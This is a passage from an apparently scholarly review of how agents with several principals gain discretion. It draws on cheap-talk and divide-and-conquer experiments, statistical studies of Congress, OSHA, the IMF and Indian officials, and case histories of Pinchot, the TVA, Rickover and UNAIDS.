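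Receivers made fewer mistakes over the 20 three-person rounds, and improved fastest in the games where their own relationship with the sender gave the wrong impression of the whole game. They showed no significant learning in the pair games. The three-person games always came later, so experience might explain some of the difference between private and public talk, but it cannot easily explain why honesty rose in some games and fell in others, as the theory predicts. Students saw the true result of the toss after every round, whereas a minister may never learn whether a warning was true.

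Other experiments make the benefits of public talk look less certain. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) also found that talking in public disciplines the sender, but much less than the theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016), the sender plays an established firm that gains by understating demand to two potential competitors. Senders were more honest than predicted, and the receivers noticed. Yet the receivers used the information badly and earned no more than they could have without messages. Even principals with an honest agent may do poorly if each one's best decision depends on what the other does.

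### A leader who favours one side

Cason and Mui studied this problem of joint action directly, with one leader and two responders. The leader's attempt to exploit one responder and reward the other fails only if both resist, and resisting always costs a point. These are the payoffs when the leader either exploits nobody or exploits one responder:

| Outcome | Leader | Exploited responder | Favoured responder |
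|---|---|---|---|
| Leader exploits nobody, nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader exploits one, nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the exploited responder resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the favoured responder resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A selfish favoured responder never resists, because she earns 9 by doing nothing and at most 8 otherwise. The exploited responder knows this and does not resist either. The leader could exploit both responders for 12 points, but in the early rounds the responders often defeated such attempts by resisting together. After the first ten rounds, leaders targeted only one responder in about 95 per cent of their attempts at exploitation.

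The responders resemble two principals who can override an agent only if both agree, and the favoured responder resembles a principal whom the agent has bribed. The comparison is imperfect because the responders have no right to direct the leader, who just has the power to take from them.

The data cover 522 participants, including 144 from an experiment that Cason and Mui first reported in 2007. Sessions took place at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The instructions used neutral terms and did not mention leaders or victims. In some sessions, after seeing the leader's move but before acting, each responder could privately tell the other whether she intended to resist. The leader knew that the responders could exchange these messages but could not read them.

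This table gives average percentages after the first 20 rounds. Exploitation is the share of rounds in which the leader exploited anyone, and joint resistance is the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both responders resisted.

| How long groups stayed together | Exploitation, no messages → messages | Joint resistance, no messages → messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 93 → 75 | 7 → 15 |
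| 8 rounds | 80 → 60 | 8 → 16 |
| Uncertain, with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round | 88 → 53 | 10 → 27 |
| 50 rounds | 67 → 44 | 14 → 22 |

Communication reduced exploitation however long the groups stayed together, but did not come close to ending it. The drop in the eight-round games was only marginally significant. Exploitation rates also varied widely between sessions, from 10 to 94 per cent in the 50-round games with messages.

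In the one-round game, messages doubled joint resistance to a bribe, although they should have made no difference if everyone were selfish. Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that some people dislike exploitation enough to give up money to stop it. However, the bribe was small. The favoured responder gave up only 2 of her 9 points when resistance succeeded, and Cason and Mui did not test larger bribes.

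### Whose promise matters

Most of the benefit came from the favoured responder's promise to resist. When both responders announced that they would resist, both did so in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on how long the groups stayed together. When only the exploited responder announced it, both resisted in 1 to 4 per cent of cases. When only the favoured responder did, both resisted in 12 to 33 per cent. A principal wronged by an agent therefore achieves little by complaining unless the principal that benefits offers to help.

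Messages also made it less common for only one of the two responders to resist, which wasted that responder's effort. Without messages, this happened in 28 to 42 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts, depending on how long groups stayed together. With messages, it happened in 22 to 29 per cent.

Repeated contact helped the leaders as well as the responders, because leaders who remembered who had resisted could make that person the next victim. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader exploited someone in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the favoured responder resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on that responder in eight of them. This count may exaggerate how often leaders retaliate, because it leaves out games in which leaders largely stopped exploiting anyone. In a statistical analysis of all the repeated games, leaders were still significantly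 more likely to switch victims after a favoured responder resisted.

Cason and Mui tested whether fear of retaliation discouraged resistance. In some eight-round games without messages, they shuffled the responders' labels every round so that leaders could not tell which responder had resisted before. Favoured responders then resisted 30 per cent of the time rather than 13, and successful joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Two principals might protect themselves similarly by not letting the agent know which of them first proposed to restrain it.

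Free conversation protects people better than a choice between two fixed messages. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when responders could write what they liked. Real principals are often committees or ministries, which might behave differently from individuals. Cason and Mui (2015), *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, put a group in each role and found that exploitation and resistance were as common as with individuals, and that communication still helped.

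In the main experiment, the responders had a channel that the leader could not block, delay or read. Cason and Mui expect real leaders to try to observe such conversations to identify and punish those who resist. Principals who learn about each other mainly through their agent may get much less protection from talking than these students did.

### Agents who report on their principals

*Competing mechanisms in games played through agents* comes closest to testing whether agents would falsely accuse one principal to another. Competing principals share agents, and each principal can make its payment to an agent depend on what all the agents report. The agents in the experiment had to report which principal had deviated from the expected arrangement. They told the truth more than half the time, even though they could have gained by tacitly colluding on a false report.

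This is mildly reassuring, but agents in this experiment gained from lying only if their false reports matched. If the head of an inspectorate falsely told the legislature that the minister had broken an agreement, there might be no second witness to contradict the claim.

A newer experiment, *Additional Experiment Treatment for “Communication, Guilt, and Agency Risk with Payoff Externalities”*, is scheduled to run from February to May 2026 and lets agents send private messages to principals. Each principal has a separate agent, so no agent has to decide what to tell two principals. In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, students also couldn't tell two people different things about the same toss, because they either faced a single receiver in private or had to send one message to both receivers in public.

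Deliberately fostering conflict is even rarer in the laboratory. Cason and Mui's leader divided two responders who began with identical interests, but only by choosing from a fixed menu of payoffs. No leader could invent an insult, leak a private remark or spoil a negotiation. Someone who tried this at work would also risk a career and a reputation built over years, while the longest relationship in these experiments lasted 50 rounds. No one has measured how often a subordinate would take that risk or how often it would succeed.

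## Statistical studies of public agencies and international organizations

Researchers who do statistical studies of real agencies seldom see what an agency told its principals. Most of them count the agency's overseers, or estimate how far apart the overseers are politically, and then test whether that measure is related to something the agency did.

An agency with several overseers may follow one of them less closely, or do its job worse, without getting more of what it wants. Only getting more of what it wants is a gain in discretion, and it is the hardest of these outcomes to measure.

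### More committees, weaker Congress

By 2010, 108 committees and subcommittees of Congress oversaw the US Department of Homeland Security, although the 9/11 Commission had recommended only one committee in each chamber. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) examined whether oversight by many committees strengthens or weakens Congress relative to the president. Earlier theorists had predicted both, because extra committees might catch more wrongdoing, or each might leave the work to the others, as in the models of neglected monitoring.

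In 2007 and 2008, Clinton, Lewis and Selin surveyed federal executives who administer or manage programmes. They approached 6,690 people, and 2,225 from 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least some of the questions. Each executive rated how much influence various groups had over policy decisions in the agency. Clinton, Lewis and Selin subtracted the rating for congressional committees from the rating for the White House. The score runs from −4, when Congress dominates completely, to +4, when the White House does. Taking the difference also helps correct for executives who use the rating scale differently, such as those who give everyone high marks.

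The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency by choosing one of six bands from "0" to "9+". In a comparison of 95 agencies, each step up, such as from 1–2 committees to 3–4, was associated with a rise of 0.22 in the White House's relative influence, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. The rise associated with going from no committees to nine or more is roughly equivalent to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the president's stays at "a good bit".

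The relationship was weaker among executives at the same agency, where each step up was associated with a rise of about 0.07, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

An agency with many different tasks might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to follow. An agency that is important to the president might attract attention from everyone. Clinton and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of policy areas an agency covers and whether it carried out President George W. Bush's priorities. They also controlled for its ideology, legal form, and shares of field staff and political appointees. When comparing individual executives, they also controlled for each one's politics, pay grade and length of service. The result hardly changed when they left out the political appointees, who might underestimate the influence of the president who chose them.

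Cause and effect could also run the other way, with more committees getting involved because the White House was already too strong. Clinton and colleagues think this unlikely, because each chamber's rules fix committees' jurisdictions in the short term. Executives who said White House involvement was growing did not report more committees. Agencies that handled Bush's priorities had more committees, but the main analysis allows for that.

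Some doubt remains about the comparison within agencies. Executives in the more political parts of the Defense Department, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported seven to eight committees on average, while those in less political parts, such as the Defense Logistics Agency, reported three to four. The White House may care more about the Joint Chiefs than about logistics, and the controls would not fully capture this. All the answers come from a single Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president in his second term.

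### Counting overseers is not measuring disagreement

Clinton and colleagues tried to separate the number of committees from the disagreement among them for 30 agencies. A large number of committees may struggle to act together even when they agree, and as few as two may disagree about everything. For each agency, the researchers listed the committees that its career executives named and used voting records to estimate the political position of each committee's median member.

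Twenty-five of the 30 agencies had at least one committee on each side of them politically, and 17 lay between the median members of the House and the Senate. Almost any attempt to move an agency's policy would therefore have met opposition from somebody in Congress. The blocking models predict that an agency in this position is safe from override.

The number of committees still had a detectable effect on Congress's relative influence, but the spread of their positions did not. Clinton and colleagues call this test speculative, because nearly every case had both many committees and disagreement among them. The result gives some support to the view that Congress loses influence because many committees are hard to coordinate, but none to the view that it loses influence because they disagree. A sample of 30 agencies is too small to rule out an effect of disagreement.

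The survey also leaves open who gained what Congress lost. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 4, and that executives start by giving both the White House and Congress a 3. Any of these changes would raise the score from 0 to 1:

| White House | Congress | Score | What probably happens to the agency's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | It grows, because one principal is weaker |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | It shrinks, because one principal is stronger |
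| 2 | 1 | 1 | It grows a good deal, because both principals are weaker |

The score cannot distinguish between these cases. Clinton and colleagues interpret the result as an advantage for the president, who can act alone while Congress has to organize a response. If the legislature in the inspectorate example split its oversight among nine committees, the minister might be the most likely to benefit and could then hold inspections close to 200. The head, who wants 450, would be worse off than under a legislature that could still push for 600.

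### One politician or several

Clinton and colleagues asked officials who influenced them, whereas *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* (Gulzar and Pasquale, 2017) examines what local officials in India delivered. It compares officials whose administrative area falls within one electoral district, and who therefore answer to one elected politician, with officials whose area straddles two or more districts and who answer to several.

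Gulzar and Pasquale used data on nearly half a million villages to study India's rural employment guarantee, the world's largest public employment programme. Officials carried it out substantially better where they answered to only one politician. Areas with one politician might differ from areas with several in other ways, so Gulzar and Pasquale also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff that should otherwise be alike. This provides better evidence that the number of politicians caused the difference than a survey taken at one moment would.

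Their explanation is that a politician will push officials to perform if she gets the benefit. When several politicians share an official, each gets only part of the credit for her own effort, so each puts in less. This resembles the problem of the audit that two principals both want but neither will pay for. It can occur without any disagreement, since every politician involved may want the programme to work.

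An official under no pressure has more freedom in one sense, since he can neglect villages with little risk of punishment. But poor delivery is weak evidence that he used this freedom to pursue his own aims. He may have received contradictory requests, or lacked a patron who could get him staff and money.

### Workplace safety enforcement

The closest real counterpart to the factory inspectorate is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers. *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process* (Kim 2005) studied enforcement by OSHA and by states that run their own safety programmes. Kim's doctoral supervisor was Thomas Hammond, who had developed the blocking model with Jack Knott.

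Kim found that an agency's level of enforcement depended mainly on which way the political institutions' preferences moved. The choices Kim classes as autonomous depended on how far those preferences diverged.

If the inspectorate's minister and legislature each raise their demands by 100 inspections, the range that is safe from override moves from 200–600 to 300–700. An observer would expect more inspections on average, because the agency is following its principals. If the minister instead asks for 100 and the legislature for 700, the range widens to 100–700 but its middle stays at 400. The average number of inspections might not change, but the actual number would be harder to predict from the principals' wishes alone.

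Kim used a form of regression that estimates both the average result and how widely results scatter. A shift in the average suggests that an agency is responding to its principals, and a wider scatter suggests that it has more room to choose. The results also varied with the distribution of policy preferences inside the agencies. This fits the blocking model, in which a wider safe range helps an agency only if the range extends towards what the agency wants.

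A wide scatter can have other causes, though. Local offices that receive conflicting signals from Washington may each guess differently about what is expected of them, and their confusion would look like autonomy in the figures. Kim concludes that agencies can "strategically maneuver among competing and divided political institutions". The enforcement pattern fits that conclusion, but it fits equally well with an agency that enforces the law as it thinks best within the range its principals allow, without any manoeuvring.

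### Agencies that join forces

Napolio (2023), in *Executive coalition building*, examined regulations that two American agencies choose to write together although neither has to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, for example, the Department of Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly suspended some response-time rules for facilities and vessels whose own spill-response resources had gone to the clean-up.

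The average joint rule takes about 21 months to go from proposal to final version, compared with 15 months for a rule by a single agency. A working group from both agencies writes a draft, sends it up both chains of command, and meets again to deal with the changes that come back. Napolio argues that agencies accept the extra work and delay to protect a policy from a president who might oppose it.

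It is harder to persuade another agency to help with a pointless rule than with a necessary one, since affected businesses can complain to Congress about both agencies. A president who knows less about the subject than the agencies do can therefore take a joint rule as a sign that the policy is worthwhile. Such a signal differs from cheap talk, which takes no effort and carries no risk for the speaker.

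The other reason is that when two agencies form a coalition, the president must either divide the same penalty between them, so that each suffers less, or impose a larger one, which hurts him more.

If this is right, agencies should team up mainly when they agree with each other and disagree with the president. An agency that agrees with the president can get its rules through alone, and agencies that disagree with each other would have to give up too much in bargaining.

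Napolio tested this on 32 agencies from 1997 to 2012. He counted two agencies as a coalition if they issued at least one joint rule during a presidential term, and he estimated their political positions from their employees' campaign donations. He mostly compared the same pair in different terms, so permanent features of the pair, such as overlapping subjects, cannot explain the result.

When two agencies were well away from the president's position, a typical increase in agreement between them raised the chance of a joint rule from 24.5 to 33.3 per cent, or about 44 additional pairs in each term. For agencies close to the president, greater agreement had no such positive effect.

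Issuing rules jointly also seems to help agencies gain discretion. Napolio studied more than 8,000 rules sent to the White House's regulatory review office, which can ask an agency to change a rule before it takes effect. The office asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to others. It asked least often when a coalition's members were moderately far from the president ideologically. Agencies that were extremely far away could expect almost certain resistance, and Napolio suggests that they formed coalitions to share the punishment. That last pattern rests on only 42 observations, each covering one agency in one term, so it is much less certain than the overall difference.

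A request for changes comes close to the definition of discretion, because it is a principal's attempt to reverse an agent's choice. However, agencies decide which rules to write together, and they might prefer to cooperate on technical matters that nobody in the White House would object to. Napolio adjusted for the year, a rule's economic importance and its effect on the states, but not for its subject. A second agency may also catch mistakes that the reviewers would otherwise correct.

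Some coalitions may not have been voluntary. In a random sample of 100 joint rules, Napolio found that the law required cooperation for only five. But a president or a court can also order agencies to work together, so he acknowledges that he does not know for certain whether any particular coalition was mandatory.

The tactic resembles building a constituency, since an ally makes it harder for the president to restrain the agency. It does not depend on divided principals, because an agency could have the same reason to seek allies if the president and Congress agreed completely and both opposed it. Napolio measured how far agencies were from the president, and separately how far they were from the House, the Senate and the Supreme Court. His method removes anything that affected every agency equally during a presidential term, which includes most of the distance between that president and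 Congress.

### Hearings that change what agencies do

Dividing oversight among many committees is likely to matter much only if oversight affects agencies, and Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that it does. He collected 14,431 "infractions", his term for criticisms of federal agencies in inspectors' reports, lists compiled by Congress's audit office, and newspaper editorials. The problems criticised range from weak enforcement to waste and fraud. Infractions that were the subject of a congressional hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that were not.

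One of his examples is the federal highway safety agency. In 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the agency to build a system for collecting defect reports. The agency was slow to begin. A House subcommittee criticized its head at a hearing in February 2002, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later.

A single success proves little, because the agency might have finished the system anyway. The same hearing covered an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which was still unfinished more than two and a half years later. Feinstein's (2017) working paper of the same title, *Congress in the Administrative State*, explains how he dealt with this problem.

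He matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing within a year with one that did not. Both had to concern the same subject and fall in the same two-year Congress. He also matched them as closely as he could on the politics of the agency, committee and chamber, the type of agency, and the amount of criticism in the press and elsewhere. He then checked whether the same kind of criticism of the same agency recurred in the following year. It did in 33.3 per cent of cases with a hearing and 40.9 per cent of those without one. The difference is 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5 per cent of the rate without a hearing.

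Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent about 47 repeated infractions a year. The effect was about as large when one party controlled both the presidency and the House as when different parties did. Conflict between the president and Congress therefore did not obviously weaken the effect of hearings, although one might expect it to if a sympathetic president could protect officials.

The estimate has weaknesses. For the infractions that attract the most political attention, such as disputed regulations and scandals over appointees, the reduction was 14.6 per cent and could be due to chance. Feinstein could not measure how much an issue mattered to donors or interest groups, which might affect both whether a committee held a hearing and whether the agency changed course. He also used criticism of an agency as the measure of its conduct, and an inspector or editorial writer who has watched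 Congress take up a problem might move on to another one even if the agency has changed nothing.

### Why some committees stay silent

Feinstein also examined which infractions lead to hearings, and here disagreement among principals does seem to protect agencies. A committee can question officials, but only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish an agency that ignores the committee. A committee whose views are unusual therefore takes a risk by drawing attention to a problem, because Congress might respond with a law that the committee likes less than the agency's current behaviour.

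Suppose that, on the blocking model's 0-to-100 scale, a committee wants policy at 30, the whole legislature wants it at 70, and the agency's current policy is at 45. If the committee holds a hearing to push the agency toward 30, the legislature might respond by passing a law. Policy could then end up at 70, which is 40 points from what the committee wants instead of 15. The committee therefore does better to say nothing, and the agency keeps its policy at 45.

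The data fit this account. A hearing was 10.6 percentage points more likely when the committee was close to its chamber's position (the 75th percentile of closeness) than when it was far from it (the 25th percentile). Hearings were also more likely when the agency's position was further from the chamber's. Here the agency gains discretion through no action of its own, because one part of its principal distrusts another.

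Feinstein concludes that Congress should give several committees power over the same agency, because one may speak up when another has a reason to stay silent. He also recommends making committees more representative of the whole chamber, which would reduce the distrust directly.

Feinstein did not test whether agencies with more committees face more hearings or repeat fewer infractions, so the case for overlapping committees is an inference from these results. That inference may not hold, because in Gailmard's model an extra committee could make each committee more likely to leave the audits to the others.

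Feinstein's conclusion and the finding that more committees leave Congress weaker could both be true, though they appear to conflict. Having many committees might help Congress catch particular failures, since any one committee can call a hearing alone, but make it harder to set an agency's general direction, which requires the committees to agree. Clinton and colleagues similarly suggest that members may use committees to win benefits for their districts while Congress loses influence over policy as a whole. An agency in this position would have little freedom to waste money but a good deal of freedom over its larger aims, unless the president directed those.

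### Divided member states

International organizations offer another test because the governments on their governing boards often want different things. In *Master or Servant?* (2010), Copelovitch studied 197 loans that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. The IMF lends to countries in financial difficulty and usually requires them to change their economic policies. Its staff negotiate and propose the loans, and an executive board representing the member states approves them. Copelovitch treated the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) as a collective principal because together they control the board in practice.

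He found that differences among the five governments helped explain the size of the loans and the number of conditions attached. In some circumstances these differences left the staff room to follow their own judgement, but in others the governments traded favours, with one supporting a loan that mattered to another and expecting help later.

Division among member states may therefore help a secretariat only when the members cannot settle it by bargaining. Governments that care about different loans can make a trade, which the staff then have to carry out, but governments that want opposite things from the same loan have less to offer each other. In terms of the blocking model, principals can agree on an override more easily when they can add other issues to the deal.

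However, the size of a loan is an awkward measure of the staff's freedom, because a generous loan might reflect either what the staff wanted or a bargain between two governments. Researchers must infer the staff's wishes separately to tell which, and an error in that inference would make obedience look like autonomy or the reverse.

### What each study measures

The studies fall into different groups according to what they measure, and only one of them records a tactic.

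| Study | What the researchers measured | Kind of result | Tactic they observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and colleagues | Executives' ratings of Congress and the White House | Weaker control by one principal | None |
| Gulzar and Pasquale | Delivery of a public employment programme | Worse performance under several principals | None |
| Kim | Enforcement of workplace-safety law | Choices the agency made for itself | None |
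| Copelovitch | Size and conditions of IMF loans | Choices by the staff, mixed with bargains among governments | None |
| Napolio | Joint rules and the White House's requests to change them | Choices the agencies made for themselves | Forming a coalition |
| Feinstein | Whether criticism of an agency recurs after a hearing | Stronger control through hearings | None |

Kim's study comes closest to showing that agencies have more discretion when their principals are divided, but its results would look the same whether or not the agencies had tried to gain that discretion. The agencies in Napolio's study did try to gain discretion, but they were responding to an unfriendly president rather than to disagreement among their principals.

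The tactic that Napolio detected is the easiest to see, because the US government publishes every joint rule under the names of the agencies that wrote it. A count of penalties or a survey about influence would not show whether an agency gave two committees different figures, or whether an official passed on an insult to keep a minister and a legislature apart. To find out, a researcher needs to know what the agency told each principal, and when. Letters, minutes and interviews sometimes contain this information, usually for one organization at a time.

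## Case histories of public agencies and international secretariats

### Pinchot wins the forest reserves

In 1905, Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, took control of the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the transfer on the House floor two years earlier, calling Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud", and had won the vote.

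*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) attributes the reversal to Pinchot's reputation and network of supporters. Pinchot publicized his bureau's work until much of the press believed nobody else knew as much about forests. He also recruited groups that had little else in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. Even some members of the House Public Lands Committee who had voted with Cannon changed sides.

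Once he had the reserves, Pinchot charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not envisaged when it passed the 1905 act. One politician grumbled that Congress usually finds out what the people want and legislates accordingly, whereas "Pinchot reverses the proceeding". Cannon's allies complained bitterly but did not stop him.

The fees are good evidence that Pinchot had discretion. President Theodore Roosevelt and Cannon already disagreed about the forests, and Pinchot's campaign reduced that disagreement by winning Congress over to the president's side, so he did not gain his discretion by setting his principals against each other.

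Roosevelt's support is the main rival explanation for Pinchot's discretion. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Gifford Pinchot* describes how the two men trusted each other and wanted the same things. Any law abolishing the fees would have faced a veto. In 1907 Congress voted to stop the president creating new reserves in six western states. Before signing the bill, Roosevelt proclaimed about 16 million acres of new reserves there, using plans Pinchot's staff had drawn up. Pinchot could not have done this under a less friendly president, even with the support of many women's clubs.

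Carpenter's other cases suggest that presidential support does not fully explain how agencies gain discretion. After 1905, Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use the Post Office's powers over obscene mail against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. The Department of the Interior had beneficiaries in every state and more than $100 million for irrigation, but its Reclamation Service wasted the money. The department had a reputation for incompetence, and its large constituency did not protect it when Congress subjected all the Service's projects to outside review.

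### Pinchot appeals to the Senate

Roosevelt left office in 1909, and Pinchot was soon at odds with his successor, William Howard Taft. Louis Glavis, an investigator in the Interior Department's land office, accused Interior Secretary Richard Ballinger of corruptly favouring 33 claims to coal land in Alaska. Taft cleared Ballinger and authorized Glavis's dismissal. In September he wrote to Pinchot that he had confidence in him and urged him not to take up Glavis's cause. Pinchot later read the letter to congressional investigators, according to the newspaper report *Pinchot Makes Most Surprising Admission on the Witness Stand*.

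The quarrel came to a head over two of Pinchot's assistants, Overton Price and Alexander Shaw, who had helped to place press articles attacking Ballinger. Taft (1910), in *Letter to Chief of the United States Forest Service Gifford Pinchot*, gives this sequence:

- On 28 December 1909, Price admitted his part to Agriculture Secretary James Wilson and offered to resign.
- On 29 December, Wilson asked Pinchot what he recommended. Pinchot did not reply.
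- On 4 January 1910, Pinchot told Wilson that he wanted a statement read in the Senate when the president's papers on the Glavis case arrived there. Wilson advised against it.
- Pinchot went ahead without telling Wilson and without consulting Taft. In his letter, which Senator Jonathan Dolliver read to the Senate on 6 January, he said that he had reprimanded the two men and that they needed no further punishment.
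- On 7 January, Taft dismissed Pinchot for "an improper appeal to Congress and the public".

Historians can judge Pinchot's intentions from letters, testimony and the timing of events, which is the strongest evidence. If he had only wanted leniency for his assistants, he could have sent his recommendation to Wilson, who had asked for it. Instead, he wanted the senators to hear his version alongside the president's. This account comes from Taft, who was justifying Pinchot's dismissal, but the public record confirms that the letter reached the Senate before Taft had ruled on the assistants.

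On 31 December 1909, Pinchot wrote to Roosevelt, who was on safari in Africa. The catalogue entry for *Letter from Gifford Pinchot to Theodore Roosevelt* (Pinchot, 1909) mentions the progressive elements of the Republican party, which were then rebelling against Taft. Pinchot therefore had the party's divisions in mind in the week he planned his statement, though this does not prove he wanted to widen them.

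Testimony is less reliable because witnesses have something to protect. The Spectator (1910) reported that Pinchot had broken a presidential regulation barring officials like him from approaching Congress without their department head's permission. It therefore mattered whether Wilson, his department head, had given it. *Wilson and Pinchot Clash* describes the two men contradicting each other under oath. Pinchot said he understood that he had express permission to write to Dolliver, and Wilson denied authorizing the letter. Both agreed they had discussed the matter beforehand, so Pinchot probably did not write on impulse.

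*Pinchot Is Removed by President*, a 1910 newspaper report, carried headlines about a plot by the Republican rebels and a letter intended to force the issue. Such reports are evidence of how people in Washington saw the letter, but not of what Pinchot wanted.

Gifford Pinchot did not start the conflict between Taft and the rebel Republicans, but he knowingly deepened it by putting an accusation against the administration before the Senate. This comes close to fostering conflict, though he acted openly and may well have believed the accusation. He seems to have wanted to stop the coal claims and save his assistants, rather than to gain more freedom for his bureau.

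If Pinchot did want more freedom, he failed to get it, and he lost his job along with Price and Shaw. The Republican majority on the congressional committee cleared Ballinger, but he resigned in 1911.

Pinchot did better at choosing his successor. Miller's *Chiefly Politics* describes how Pinchot and Herbert Smith, the Forest Service's publicity chief, feared that Taft would appoint an outsider. Smith sent telegrams through a network of Yale men, who put forward Pinchot's old friend Henry Graves. Taft, another Yale man, appointed Graves on 12 January without knowing who was behind the suggestion. Smith and Pinchot called this a "benevolent conspiracy". Miller relies largely on what the two men wrote decades later, and they may have exaggerated their cleverness.

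The arrangement did not give Pinchot lasting control. By 1919 Graves believed that Pinchot was trying to replace him as the leader of American forestry, and the two men communicated only through third parties.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its farm allies

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region across seven states. Private power companies fought it in the courts, and some politicians wanted to control it more tightly. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency in the early 1940s and described in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) how it protected itself.

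TVA handed much of its farm programme, including the distribution of fertilizer, to the region's state agricultural colleges and their advisory services. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. In return, TVA gained allies who would defend it in Congress. Selznick called this cooptation, meaning bringing outsiders into an organization's decisions to ward off a threat.

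TVA then gave up most of its plan to keep a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs, because its allies among the farm interests wanted the land in private hands. Its agricultural staff also sided with the colleges against two other federal agencies, the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor farmers. TVA became safer from its opponents in Washington, but local farm leaders decided how it used part of its freedom.

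TVA let its allies run a programme, but an agency can give new groups a hearing without giving up so much. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, recounts research on the Army Corps of Engineers after the environmental law of 1969. The Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganized and let citizens take part in its decisions, but it kept developing water resources and at most delayed or modified its projects.

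Politicians disagreed about TVA before it made these alliances, so the agency did not create that division. It did worsen its relations with other farm agencies, but this seems to have been a side effect of the alliance rather than its purpose. Self-protection may not have been the main motive. Harcourt Morgan, the director in charge of agriculture, had been president of the University of Tennessee and believed in working through the colleges. He might have made the same arrangement even if nobody had threatened TVA.

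The Tennessee Valley Authority survived, but its chairman, Arthur Morgan, lost his job after appealing to Congress. Morgan had publicly accused his two fellow directors of dishonesty. In March 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt summoned all three and asked for evidence. Morgan refused to give it to him and insisted that only Congress could investigate properly. Roosevelt dismissed him, and the courts upheld the dismissal. Congress did investigate, but a majority of the investigating committee cleared the other directors.

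### Rickover's two offices

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the development of the nuclear submarine, held two posts at once from 1949. He ran the reactor programme in the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the matching branch of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. If either organization resisted a proposal, he could pursue it through the other. Accounts of his career describe him drafting a request from one office and then the reply from the other.

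The Navy had wanted a submarine reactor sooner than the Atomic Energy Commission, which had other priorities. Rickover did not create this disagreement between his principals. They gave him a post in each organization so that the two could work together.

Rickover also had supporters in Congress. Navy selection boards refused to promote him to rear admiral in 1951 and 1952, so he would have to retire in 1953. Members of Congress protested, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of other captains. The Navy convened a new board with instructions to choose an officer with experience in nuclear propulsion, and Rickover got his promotion. He remained in charge for nearly three more decades, long past the normal retirement age.

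Rickover argued for nuclear-powered surface warships in testimony to congressional committees, and in the 1960s Congress funded such ships although the secretary of defense had not requested them. In those years Rickover also interviewed and selected the officers who would serve on nuclear ships.

Rickover's testimony alone doesn't show whether he was playing Congress off against the Navy, and the committees had their own reasons to listen to him. His first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955, and politicians liked being associated with a programme that worked. His 1953 promotion plainly increased the tension between Congress and the Navy, but how much of the campaign for it he directed himself is harder to establish.

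Navy Secretary John Lehman forced Rickover to retire in January 1982. The following day, President Reagan signed an order that kept the double post for his successors but gave each an eight-year term. The government evidently found the arrangement useful and objected mainly to one man holding the job indefinitely.

### Six secretariats and the founding of UNAIDS

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization. By the early 1990s, six secretariats connected with the United Nations ran separate AIDS programmes. The World Health Organization (WHO) had the largest role, and in 1987 alone it raised $37 million for its programme. By 1993, donors including the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted a single new body to take over the work. The six secretariats openly opposed the idea, but the donors let them design the new body.

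*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations (2012)* explains this as a bargain. The donors first threatened to cut off money for the six programmes, but the threat was not credible because the new body would need the secretariats' expertise and local contacts. Each secretariat covered a different part of the problem, from medicine to education, so the donors could not easily leave one out. The donors offered the secretariats control over the new body's design to persuade them to contribute their knowledge.

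The argument requires that the staff want less change than the states do and that designing the new body takes them considerable effort. The staff may then gain more discretion as their disagreement with the states grows, because the states have to offer them more to get them to make that effort. If the work takes little effort, the staff can't credibly threaten to hold back, and greater disagreement reduces their discretion as usual.

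The secretariats first wanted to choose the board themselves. They settled for one with 22 rotating seats for states, permanent seats for the six organizations and five seats for civil society groups. Only the states could vote. The secretariats also lost on the main issue, because UNAIDS was created and WHO closed its own AIDS programme.

The donors disagreed with the six secretariats but broadly agreed among themselves. UNAIDS therefore shows an agent gaining discretion from expertise, not from division among its principals. The donors also could not set the secretariats against each other.

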